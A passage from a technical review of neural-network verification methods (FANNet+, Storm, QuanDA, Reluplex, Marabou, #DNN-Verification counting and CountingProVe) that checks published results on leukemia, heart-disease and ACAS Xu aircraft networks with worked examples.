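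The largest reported speed-up, 8,000 times, seems to come from the leukemia network, where FANNet's average time reached about 2.4 hours and FANNet+ took less than a second. The improvement is real, but FANNet was very slow to begin with. At ±10% noise, running the heart-disease network on all 194,481 patterns would require about 113 million multiplications, which a compiled program can do in less than the 15 seconds FANNet+ needed.

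### A longer list of counterexamples

The faster search also let Naseer and colleagues collect more counterexamples, still by blocking each one and searching again. On the heart-disease network, with a five-minute limit, FANNet found 15, 26 and 117 counterexamples at the three noise bounds, and FANNet+ found 100, 706 and 2,181. Matching the counts to the bounds in this order assumes that they rise with the noise, which is the natural way to read the chart. The whole-percent grid for a single input at ±1% has only 81 patterns, so if FANNet+ used that grid, its count of 100 must include counterexamples from several seed inputs.

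On the leukemia network, FANNet+'s longer list of counterexamples corrected FANNet's finding about the fifth gene, i5. With noise of up to ±40%, FANNet+ found some counterexamples with positive noise on i5, where FANNet had found none. Naseer and colleagues took this as evidence that a larger collection of counterexamples gives more precise results.

FANNet+'s list was incomplete too, however, and its speed put the decisive check, restricting i5 to positive noise, within reach.

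The evidence on robustness bias is also limited. In the leukemia network, errors that turned ALL into AML remained rare. Noise caused errors in both directions in the heart-disease network, but it more often made the network classify a healthy patient as having narrowing than the reverse. Patients with narrowing made up about 55% of that network's training data, compared with about 70% for the larger class in the leukemia data. Naseer and colleagues suggest that the milder imbalance explains the milder bias. The two cases fit that explanation, but they are a weak test of it because the networks also differ in size, data and accuracy.

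### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (2017) describes how an array of 45 neural networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 2_2, for example, covers the second advisory and the second time range.

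Each network takes five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) and selects the one with the lowest score, unlike the classifiers described so far. Six hidden layers of 50 neurons give each network 300 ReLUs and 13,305 parameters. This is about 83 times the 160 parameters that *Optimized SMT-based model checking for trained DNN analysis* lists for the leukemia network, which accounts for Naseer and colleagues' statement that FANNet+ handles networks about 80 times larger.

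They checked four safety properties that earlier researchers had defined:

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder is far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score, so it is not the worst option |
| 3 | The intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching | The network does not advise "clear of conflict" |
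| 4 | The intruder is close, directly ahead and flying away, but more slowly than one's own aircraft | The network does not advise "clear of conflict" |

A counterexample here is any input in the stated situation that breaks the requirement. The properties cover a region of possible inputs, with no seed input or noise. FANNet could not check these properties within 24 hours. Symbolic inputs alone did not solve the problem either. According to Naseer and colleagues, adding the bounds of such a large region can make the property too big for the model checker.

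The type of solver probably also matters. nuXmv passes its arithmetic to MathSAT, a general-purpose SMT solver. The 2017 experiments in *Reluplex* included eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit per query. MathSAT solved two of them, in 34 minutes and 2.7 hours. Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks, solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### Searching along points and lines

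FANNet+ therefore searches only part of each region. Its simpler method, coarse-grain verification, checks inputs at regular intervals. It took a few seconds per network and found no violations, although many of the networks do violate property 2. Naseer and colleagues conclude that the method suits only properties that fail over large parts of the region.

The steps they chose suggest a simpler explanation. For property 4, the distance ranges from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, but the step is 1,000 feet, so only one distance fits. The steps for the two speeds are also wider than their ranges. The angle runs from −0.06 to 0.06 radians in steps of 0.1, which allows two values, and the property fixes the heading at 0. The search therefore covers at most two inputs per network. For property 3, the published step is 10⁻⁹ for every input, which would mean more than 10⁴⁹ points. No computer could check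 that many one by one in a few seconds, so the entry may be a mistake.

The other method, random input segmentation, searches along lines. For property 4 it works like this:

1. Divide the range of each input into equal segments. Naseer and colleagues used 2 for distance, 3 for angle, 1 for heading and 4 for each speed.
2. Choose one input to vary, such as distance, and hold the other four fixed.
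3. Take one combination of segments for the fixed inputs, and draw a random value from each segment.
4. Run the model checker with the fixed inputs as constants and the distance as an unknown that can take any value in its range.
5. If it finds a violation, stop. If not, move on to the next combination. With distance as the variable there are 3 × 1 × 4 × 4 = 48 of them.
6. Choose another input to vary and repeat.

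Working through all five inputs takes 224 runs. The runs are independent, so different processors can do them at the same time.

Each run covers a whole line of inputs, so it is much more likely to hit a region of errors than a single point is. Suppose both features of the toy network can take any value from 98 to 102. The network is wrong when x₂ − x₁ exceeds 2.5, which happens in about 7% of that square, so four random points have a 25% chance of finding an error. Random input segmentation with two segments per feature also takes four runs. When x₁ varies, it finds an error if the value drawn for x₂ from the upper segment is above 100.5, which has a probability of 75%. The probability is also 75% when x₂ varies, so the chance that at least one run finds an error is about 94%.

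There is still a 6% chance of missing the error, and the method can never prove safety because lines fill none of the volume of a five-dimensional region, however many there are. If no run finds an error, FANNet+ reports "no counterexample found" rather than declaring the network safe. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up completeness, but stress that it raises no false alarms, since it uses the exact network and inputs from within the region. Like a gradient-based attack, FANNet+ either confirms an error on ACAS Xu or gives an inconclusive result.

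### Comparison with Reluplex and Marabou

Naseer and colleagues ran the same four properties through Reluplex and its successor, Marabou. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. At first it allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, and it repairs the mismatch during the search. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after repeated repairs have failed. *Reluplex* reports that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to resolve the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are mainly used for images.

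All three tools had two hours per property and network. The results for the 45 networks were:

| Property | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 proofs, 24 timeouts | 28 proofs, 17 timeouts | 45 timeouts |
| 2 | 40 violations, 2 proofs, 3 timeouts | 34 violations, 1 proof, 10 timeouts | 34 violations, 11 timeouts |
| 3 | 3 violations, 42 proofs | 3 violations, 42 proofs | 3 violations, 2 with none found, 40 timeouts |
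| 4 | 3 violations, 42 proofs | 3 violations, 42 proofs | 4 violations, 31 with none found, 10 timeouts |

FANNet+ did reasonably well at finding violations. On property 2 it found as many as Marabou, including three that Marabou missed, and it never reported "no counterexample found" where another tool had found a violation. But Reluplex found violations of property 2 in six networks (1_3, 1_5, 1_6, 1_7, 3_2 and 5_3) on which FANNet+ ran out of time, so the paper's appendix is wrong to say that FANNet+ found a counterexample whenever either of the other tools did. The main text correctly makes an exception for timeouts.

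FANNet+ is much less useful when a property holds. For properties 3 and 4, Reluplex and Marabou each produced 84 proofs that FANNet+ could not have produced however long it ran. Its many timeouts make it look slightly worse than it was, because a single unfinished run counts as a timeout for the whole property, even if FANNet+ found no violation on any of the other lines.

The comparison does not show which tool is faster. Reluplex and Marabou ran on a virtual machine, and Naseer and colleagues say they wanted to check whether the results agreed, not to compare speed. The two-hour limit also put Reluplex at a disadvantage. In the 2017 experiments, it proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks but took an average of 2.7 hours for each.

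Most of the violations are also less alarming than they look. Reluplex found in 2017 that 35 networks broke property 2, but its developers later judged this acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away.

### A violation that two other tools had ruled out

The fourth violation of property 4 is in network 2_2, for which both Reluplex and Marabou had proved that the property holds. Naseer and colleagues report confirming FANNet+'s counterexample with Maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface, and conclude that the other two tools were wrong. Naseer repeats the claim in the 2024 dissertation.

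If they were right, this would be serious, because two widely used verifiers would have declared an unsafe region safe. That is not impossible, since Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

However, the counterexample they published does not meet the conditions of property 4. The input is [1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720]:

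| Input | Published value | Range in property 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,600 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to the intruder | 3 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Relative heading | 0 | 0 |
| Own speed | 1,100 | at least 1,000 |
| Intruder's speed | 720 | 700 to 800 |

The angle is in radians, so 3 is about 172 degrees and the intruder is almost directly behind. Both aircraft are flying in the same direction and the intruder is slower by 380 feet per second, so they are moving apart. "Clear of conflict" is therefore sensible advice. Running the network in Maraboupy could confirm that it gives this advice, but the input would still not violate a property about intruders directly ahead.

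On the published evidence, the three tools did not test the same thing in this case, and there is no reason to doubt the proofs by Reluplex and Marabou. The 3 could be a misprint, although it appears in both versions of the paper. If the true value was 0.03, for instance, the input would be inside the region and the violation might be real. Running network 2_2 once on the corrected input would show whether it is.

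Another possible cause is a mix-up of scales. MathWorks notes in its MATLAB documentation that the ACAS Xu networks exist with different normalizations, and its example rescales both the weights and the inputs before checking a property. Bounds written for one version would describe a different region if applied to another. Whatever the cause, without network 2_2, FANNet+ found no violation that Reluplex had missed in the ACAS Xu networks.

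## Storm and QuanDA: from finding errors to estimating their probability

A counterexample shows that noise can cause an error, but not how often it will. A network that fails on one noise pattern in ten million and a network that fails on half of them both fail the same robustness check. In 2022, Naseer's group replaced nuXmv with Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the chance that the leukemia classifier still classifies a noisy input correctly. Storm can give exact probabilities for a noise grid. In 2023 the group published QuanDA, which estimates probabilities by sampling and can run on the larger aircraft networks. QuanDA's estimates are unreliable, and on the aircraft networks many contradict proofs by other tools.

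### How Storm turns noise into a probability

nuXmv treats the noise as a free choice and looks for any choice that breaks the property. Storm also needs to know how likely each choice is. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, describe its simplest type of model, the discrete-time Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. The user can then ask for the probability of reaching a certain kind of state, such as one with the correct class.

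Storm accepts models in a language called PRISM. For the two-feature toy network with whole-percent noise of up to ±2%, a model could look like this:

```
dtmc
formula h1 = max(0, p1 - p2 + 5);
formula h2 = max(0, p2 - p1);

module noise
  s  : [0..2] init 0;
  p1 : [-2..2] init 0;
  p2 : [-2..2] init 0;

  [] s=0 -> 1/5:(p1'=-2)&(s'=1) + 1/5:(p1'=-1)&(s'=1)
          + 1/5:(p1'=0)&(s'=1)  + 1/5:(p1'=1)&(s'=1)
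          + 1/5:(p1'=2)&(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 1/5:(p2'=-2)&(s'=2) + 1/5:(p2'=-1)&(s'=2)
          + 1/5:(p2'=0)&(s'=2)  + 1/5:(p2'=1)&(s'=2)
          + 1/5:(p2'=2)&(s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

The first step draws the noise on x₁ and the second draws the noise on x₂. The query `P=? [F (s=2 & h1>=h2)]` returns the probability that the network outputs class A. Three of the 25 patterns are counterexamples, so the probability is 22/25, or 0.88. One query covers the whole grid, with no need to block patterns and search again, but the result doesn't show which patterns fail.

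The 1/5 entries make all 25 patterns equally likely. This implies that the largest noise is as common as none at all, and that the error in one feature has no connection with the error in the other. Other assumptions give quite different answers for the same network:

| Assumption about the noise | Probability of a correct class |
|---|---|
| All 25 patterns are equally likely | 0.88 |
| Small noise is more common (probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16 from −2% to +2%) | 0.96 |
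| Both features are always off by the same percentage | 1 |
| The features are always off by opposite percentages | 0.80 |

To get a realistic probability, a laboratory would have to measure how its instruments err. The result also depends on the grid step. Half-percent steps give 6 counterexamples among 81 patterns, or a 0.93 probability of correct classification, and continuous noise also gives about 0.93.

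### The leukemia classifier under relative noise

In *Considering the Impact of Noise on Machine Learning Accuracy*, Naseer, Bhatti and colleagues (2024) ran Storm on the leukemia classifier with only some of the 32 correctly classified test inputs. They used the earlier nuXmv results to pick the most vulnerable inputs in each class, so the probabilities describe the hardest cases rather than the average patient.

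With relative noise in steps of 1%, the probability of a correct class was 1.0 up to ±11%, which matches the noise tolerance FANNet had found. It fell slowly at larger bounds. A chart by Naseer shows a probability of 0.98, apparently at ±20%, the largest bound. The grid for one input at ±20% has about 116 million patterns, so a failure rate of 2% would mean over 2 million counterexamples, far more than FANNet could list. But if the patterns were equally likely, the network would classify a patient's noisy measurement correctly 98 times in 100.

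A reported probability of 1.0 is weaker than a proof unless the calculation is exact. A single counterexample on the five-gene grid at ±11% would lower the probability by less than 0.0000002, which rounding could easily hide. Storm offers exact rational arithmetic to avoid this. Rounding matters little here, because nuXmv had already shown that there were no counterexamples.

Only the AML inputs became less likely to be classified correctly as the noise grew. FANNet had found the same direction of error, but from incomplete lists of counterexamples, while Storm covers the whole grid. A comparison of the most vulnerable inputs still includes only a few patients.

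Naseer and colleagues also looked at each gene separately. The fifth gene was the most sensitive to negative noise and the least sensitive to positive noise, and the reverse was true of the third.

The published values for individual genes are hard to interpret, however. The chart's scale runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, although noise within ±11% causes no errors and should give a probability of 1. This is possibly because the query computed the probability that the class is correct *and* the noise has the chosen sign. For positive noise on x₁ in the toy network, that probability is 10/25 = 0.4, even though the network classifies every such pattern correctly. If so, the chart can still be used to rank the genes, but its values are not the probability of a correct diagnosis.

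### Why normalized noise showed no such differences

Naseer and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise on the normalized values, in steps of 0.01 up to 0.1, under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. The network already made errors at 0.01, the smallest bound. It did equally badly on both classes, and the genes showed no visible differences under L-infinity noise.

To explain this, they suggest that the same normalized noise can be realistic for one feature and unrealistic for another. In their example, noise of 0.01 changes a raw value of 10,000 by 100 units and a raw value of 100 by 1 unit, but both changes are 1% of the raw value. The same network withstands 11% noise on all five genes at once, so if noise of 0.01 is a 1% change, it should cause no errors.

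The mistake is to multiply 0.01 by the feature's value. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.01 is 1% of the feature's *range*, which is more than 11% of the value whenever the value is less than an eleventh of the range. Low readings of a gene that varies widely between patients could be this small, so a corrected version of the explanation is plausible. The raw values and ranges of the five genes for the tested patients would show whether it is right.

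The original FANNet model normalized with the mean and standard deviation instead. If the Storm model did the same, 0.01 would be 1% of a standard deviation, which is at most 0.5% of the range. Errors at such a small bound would be harder to explain.

The overlap between the L2 and L-infinity results is also odd. With five genes and steps of 0.01, an L-infinity bound of 0.01 allows 243 noise patterns, while an L2 bound of 0.01 allows only 11 (no noise, or one step up or down in a single gene). Such different sets would not normally give the same probability. A scaling error in the model is one possible cause.

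Naseer and colleagues attribute the missing class difference to the network's low robustness under normalized noise. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the noise steps were too coarse. If both classes fail at 0.01, a difference might appear at 0.001. The experiment therefore doesn't show that normalized noise hides robustness bias.

Relative noise also doesn't require raw inputs. For the earlier pair of features, with values of 10,000 and 100 and ranges of 20,000 and 1,000, relative noise of ±2% becomes ±0.01 and ±0.002 after normalization. Any verifier that accepts a separate bound for each feature can check this noise directly.

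### Retraining on balanced data

FANNet's results could not show whether the surplus of ALL samples in the training data had made AML inputs more fragile. *Poster* (2023), a short conference paper by Naseer and Shafique, adds the missing comparison. They trained ten networks on all 38 training samples and another ten after randomly deleting ALL samples until each class had 11, for a total of 22. They used Storm to compute the probability of correct classification under noise of up to ±20%.

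In the networks trained on the full data, noise lowered the probability for AML but not for ALL. In the networks trained on balanced data, the classes were about equally robust to small noise. At larger noise the bias reversed, and the probability fell for ALL but stayed near 1.0 for AML.

This is good evidence that the mix of training samples affects which class is fragile. The reversal also shows that equal numbers don't guarantee equal robustness, and Naseer concludes that the imbalance is only one part of a more complicated problem. Deleting samples to balance the classes also shrank the training set and removed variety from only one class. A third group of networks, trained on 22 samples with the original class proportions, would help separate these effects.

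### How QuanDA estimates a probability

Storm's model, like FANNet's, grows with the noise grid. QuanDA samples instead. It starts with ranges for a network's inputs, assumes that all values in those ranges are equally likely, and works forward one layer at a time:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron with interval arithmetic.
2. Divide each neuron's interval into equal parts, called strata. Naseer used five.
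3. Take every combination of strata for the neurons feeding a layer, draw a random value from each stratum, and compute the layer's outputs.
4. Record how often each output stratum occurs with each input stratum. Weight these scores by the probabilities of the input strata, then rescale them to add up to 1.
5. Use the results as the input probabilities for the next layer. At the output, use just two strata, safe and unsafe.
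6. Repeat the procedure and average the results.

Drawing from every stratum spreads the samples across the whole interval. But a layer of 50 neurons with five strata each has 5⁵⁰ combinations, or about 9 × 10³⁴. QuanDA therefore divides large layers into groups, samples each group separately and adds up the partial sums. Ten groups of five neurons, for example, would need only 31,250 combinations in total.

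The outputs of a layer don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. One repetition on an ACAS Xu network took 4.5 minutes. Naseer reports a speed-up of roughly 3,600 times, measured only on the first hidden layer and against a single processor thread. The test machine's processor had 32 cores, so a program using all of them would have narrowed the gap considerably.

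Naseer designed QuanDA partly to avoid assuming, as earlier work did, that the values of hidden neurons are spread evenly over their ranges. The experiments showed that these values are not evenly spread, even when the inputs are. In the first hidden layer of network 5_9, some neurons were almost always zero. The toy network's hidden values are also unevenly spread, since h₂ is zero for 15 of the 25 noise patterns.

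### Interval bounds and lost connections between neurons

Naseer calls QuanDA's interval bounds "exact". They are exact in the first hidden layer, where each input can vary independently. In later layers they are usually too wide, because they combine extreme values that cannot occur together.

In the toy network with noise of up to ±2%, h₁ lies between 1 and 9 and h₂ between 0 and 4. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds them. Interval arithmetic gives it a range of 1 to 13, but its true range is 5 to 9, since h₁ falls whenever h₂ rises above zero. The wider interval contains every possible value, but if QuanDA divided it into five strata, the neuron's value could never fall in the lowest or the highest.

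QuanDA also loses these connections when it passes on probabilities, because it keeps a separate set for each neuron. This can badly distort the result. The toy network makes an error when h₂ exceeds h₁, which happens for 12% of the patterns. A method that uses the exact probabilities of every value of h₁ and of h₂ but treats the two as independent would give an error probability of 15/625, or 2.4%, a fifth of the true value.

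The weighting in step 4 causes a further problem. As Naseer describes it, QuanDA weights the samples by the strata of one input neuron at a time, then combines the results for all the input neurons. Suppose two independent neurons are each "high" with a probability of 0.9, and the next neuron is high only if both are. The correct probability is 0.81. With two strata per neuron, only one of the four sampled combinations gives a high output, and weighting by either input neuron alone gives 0.45. Averaging the two results still gives 0.45. (The published formula adds them instead, which would make the probabilities of all the strata total 2, so it presumably omits a division.)

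### What Hoeffding's inequality covers

To decide how many repetitions it needs, QuanDA uses Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, their average M and its expected value E satisfy

P(|M − E| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Here t is the deviation the user will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of a larger deviation, gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

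For a deviation of 0.05 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and n is 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 repetitions are enough. Naseer's main results use a deviation of 0.05 at 87% confidence, which requires 547 repetitions. At 4.5 minutes each, 547 repetitions run one after another take about 41 hours, and 738 take about 55 hours. Halving the deviation would quadruple these times.

The inequality limits only the random variation between repetitions. E is the average the procedure would give over endless repetitions, so if the procedure is biased, E differs from the true probability, and running more repetitions doesn't correct this. In the toy network, the true chance of a correct class is 88%, but a method that treats h₁ and h₂ as independent would converge on 97.6%. After 738 repetitions, its average would very probably be within 5 percentage points of 97.6%.

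Naseer acknowledges that the bounds hold for individual layers but are not available for the network's final output. But the caption of the table of final ACAS Xu probabilities gives a deviation of 0.05 and 87% confidence.

### The ACAS Xu estimates against the proofs

QuanDA estimated the probability that three safety properties hold on each of the 45 aircraft networks. Earlier proofs provide a direct test of the estimates for two of these properties, since a property that holds for every input in a region has a probability of 1.

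In 2017 Reluplex proved property 1, which caps the "clear of conflict" score at 1,500, for 41 of the 45 networks. QuanDA estimated the probability that this property holds at 0.01 or less for 41 of the 45. At least 37 networks must be in both groups. The true probability for those networks is 1, so QuanDA's estimates are too low by at least 0.99.

Naseer's property 3 in this experiment is usually numbered property 4, and concerns a slower intruder directly ahead. Reluplex and Marabou each proved it for 42 networks. QuanDA's estimates range from 0.40 to 0.99, and only one of the 45 is at least 0.95.

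The overly wide intervals are a more likely cause of these results than swapped labels. They let QuanDA sample hidden values that no real input produces, and the resulting scores could easily exceed 1,500. Swapped labels would not explain the results. If the figures were the probabilities of a *violation*, the estimates for property 1 would look reasonable, but those for property 4 would imply that networks proven safe fail on at least 40% of the inputs.

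A much simpler method avoids all of this by drawing random inputs from the region, running the network on each and counting the failures. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the final output, because E is the true probability. A deviation of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 738 runs. For an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10 million multiplications, which a computer finishes in well under a second. The same runs can record the values of the hidden neurons.

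Random testing can still miss rare errors. A network that fails on 0.4% of the inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 738 random tests. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) compute lower and upper limits on the probability of an error that hold with certainty. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports such limits for ACAS Xu networks.

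## Counting every violating input

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) set out to count exactly how many inputs in a region make a network violate a stated property. Their algorithm splits the region into boxes until each one is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe boxes. It is too slow for all but very small networks, so they also designed CountingProVe, which computes bounds on the count that hold with high probability. But on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, random sampling gives much narrower bounds in a tiny fraction of the time.

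### The violation rate

Marzari and colleagues express the count as a violation rate:

violation rate = (allowed inputs that violate the property) / (all allowed inputs)

For noise, the allowed inputs are the noisy versions of a seed input, and a violation is a misclassification. The two-feature toy network has 3 counterexamples among its 25 noise patterns at ±2%, so its violation rate is 12%. If inputs can take any value, both counts are infinite, and the rate has to be a ratio of volumes instead. Marzari and colleagues avoid this by assuming that input values vary in small steps, as numbers in a computer always do.

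If all allowed inputs are equally likely, the violation rate is the probability of an error. Developers could use it to rank networks that all fail the yes-or-no check, or try to lower it during training.

### Cutting the region into boxes

The exact algorithm can use any sound and complete verifier. It handles a region as follows:

1. Run the verifier to look for a violation. If there is none, the region adds nothing to the count.
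2. If there is one, run the verifier again to look for a safe point. If there is none, the whole region is unsafe, so add its size to the count.
3. If the region contains both, cut it in half and start again on each half.

The paper's example is a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. That makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 are violations. Three cuts are enough to produce this total, for example:

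| First input | Second input | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 51 × 101 = 5,151 | unsafe |
| 0 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 1 | 50 × 51 = 2,550 | unsafe |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.49 | 25 × 50 = 1,250 | unsafe |
| 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.49 | 25 × 50 = 1,250 | safe |

The three unsafe boxes add up to 8,951 points, a violation rate of 87.7%.

These cuts involve seven regions, counting the ones the algorithm cuts further. The safe box needs one verifier run and the other six regions need two each, for a total of 13. FANNet's method of blocking one counterexample at a time would need 8,952 runs. When the verifier finds no safe point in the first box, that single run shows that all 5,151 points in the box are violations.

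Boxes are less efficient along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The toy network makes an error when x₂ − x₁ exceeds 2.5, so the boundary is a slanted line, and the algorithm must keep cutting every box that the line crosses. Halving the step size roughly doubles the number of boxes along the line. With five inputs the boundary has four dimensions, so the same change can multiply the number of boxes along it by 16. With continuous inputs the cutting would never end, because no finite set of boxes fits a slanted boundary exactly.

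In the experiments, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes on three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. On networks with five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. Even the two-input counts were slow if the counter used steps of 0.001, as CountingProVe did, because a compiled program could run such a small network on all of the grid's roughly one million points in about a second.

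### Why counting is harder than finding

Checking whether any violation exists is NP-complete. Counting the violations is in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting solutions when a proposed solution is easy to check. A #P-complete problem is among the hardest in this class, since a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in #P, and nobody has found such a method.

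To prove that counting violations is #P-complete, Marzari and colleagues turn a logical formula into a ReLU network whose violations match the formula's solutions one to one. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and the network needs three building blocks:

- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise.
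- To test whether all n parts of the formula are true, add up their values and check whether the total is n.

Take the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)". Its two parts become

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(a − c)

and the network outputs y₁ + y₂. If an output of 2 counts as a violation, four of the eight possible inputs are violations, and these are exactly the formula's four solutions. A fast way to count violations would therefore also count the solutions of such formulas, a problem that Leslie Valiant proved #P-complete in 1979.

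The match depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If fractions were allowed, a = b = c = 0.5 would also give an output of 2 without corresponding to any solution.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that counting is #P-complete even for narrow networks with one input and three neurons per hidden layer, provided the networks can be deep. They pack all the true and false values into the digits of a single number. Their proof covers a finite set of such numbers, and it is an open question whether it extends to every real input between 0 and 1.

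Approximating the count can also be hard. A method that always came within a fixed factor of the true count would return zero exactly when there were no violations, so it would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any violation exists. Approximate counters therefore have to give up a guarantee of either accuracy or speed.

### CountingProVe: count one piece and scale up

CountingProVe gives up the promise of a close answer. It cuts the region repeatedly, keeps one side at random each time, and counts violations only in the small piece that remains:

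1. Sample inputs from the current region and collect the ones that violate the property.
2. Choose an input feature and cut the region at the median of the collected violations, so that each side has about half of them.
3. Keep one side, chosen by a fair coin flip, and discard the other.
4. After s cuts, count the violations in the remaining piece exactly.
5. Multiply the count by 2ˢ to allow for the discarded pieces, divide it by the size of the original region, and lower the result slightly by multiplying it by 2^(−β).
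6. Repeat the whole procedure t times and report the smallest result.

The result is a lower limit on the violation rate, even if the cuts are badly uneven. Any particular violation survives s coin flips with probability 2^(−s), wherever the cuts fall. Multiplying by 2ˢ cancels this, so the average result of step 5 is 2^(−β) times the true rate. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. A single run therefore overestimates the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The reported limit is wrong only if all t runs overestimate, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

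Uneven cuts make the limit less useful. In the toy network, suppose a single cut separates noise of −2% on x₁ from all higher values, leaving two of the three counterexamples on one side and one on the other. Doubling the count on one side gives 4/25 = 16% or 2/25 = 8%, which average to the true 12%. But CountingProVe reports the smallest of 350 results, which would almost certainly be just under 8%. To keep the cuts even, Marzari and colleagues used up to 3 million samples to find each median.

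For an upper limit, they run the same procedure on the safe inputs and subtract the result from 100%. They claim at least 99% confidence in the resulting interval, but this is slightly too high. Each limit has up to a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so the guaranteed confidence that both are right is about 98.4%.

The factor 2^(−β) also sets a minimum width for the interval. If the true rate is v and every cut is perfectly even, the interval runs from 2^(−β)v to 1 − 2^(−β)(1 − v). Its width is then 1 − 2^(−β), which is about 1.4 percentage points at β = 0.02, however small v is. A smaller β would narrow the interval but require more runs. On one two-input network with a true rate of 55.22%, 350 runs took 34 minutes and gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5%. Five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds but gave an interval from 19% to 84%.

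### ACAS Xu: four hours or half a second

Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe using property 2, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder, on 34 of the ACAS Xu networks. The exact counter timed out after 24 hours on every network. CountingProVe took an average of 242 minutes and produced intervals averaging 2.83 percentage points wide. For network 2_7, the violation rate was between 2.35% and 5.22%.

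For network 3_3, CountingProVe took 245 minutes to find an interval of 0% to 2.54%. An ordinary verifier proved in 74 seconds that this network has no violations.

Two later papers make it possible to check the other intervals. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, sped up the exact count by checking many boxes at once on a graphics processor. They also used tighter bounds on each neuron, which reduce the number of cuts. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) includes estimates from a million random inputs per network, each of which took about half a second. Three networks appear in all three papers:

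| Network | Exact rate | Time | CountingProVe interval | Time | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.30% to 3.61% | 243 min | 1.44% |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.10% to 2.61% | 247 min | 0.15% |
| 5_8 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min | 1.96% to 4.65% | 241 min | 2.26% |

The times come from different computers, but that can't explain such a large gap. Random sampling also has a guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million samples put the true rate within 0.16 percentage points of the estimate at 99% confidence, an interval about a ninth as wide as CountingProVe's average.

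Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli defend slower methods with an example of a rare error. They drew a million random inputs for a network with three inputs and found no violations, whereas their exact counter returned a rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a million samples contain 1.2 violations on average and have a 30% chance of containing none. Sampling still gave a correct bound, since a million samples without a violation show with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.0005%. Sampling cannot show that the rate is zero, but an ordinary verifier can check that without counting. CountingProVe also has trouble with rare errors, because it uses random samples to decide where to split the input space.

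The faster exact counter is still an advance. It also handled a robot navigation network with 13 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, finding a violation rate of 22.13% in 5 hours 41 minutes. Bugs and rounding can make an exact count wrong, but it has no sampling error.

### NPAQ: counting for binarized networks

Baluta, Shen and colleagues had tried approximate counting four years earlier on a simpler kind of network, in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019). Their tool, NPAQ, works on binarized networks, whose hidden neurons have weights of +1 or −1 and output only +1 or −1, so the whole network can be written as a logical formula with yes-or-no variables.

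Each neuron becomes a rule about how many of its inputs are switched on. In the paper's example, a neuron adds three inputs, subtracts 2 and rescales the result, and it outputs +1 if

0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0

This simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Since each input is +1 or −1, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of the three are +1.

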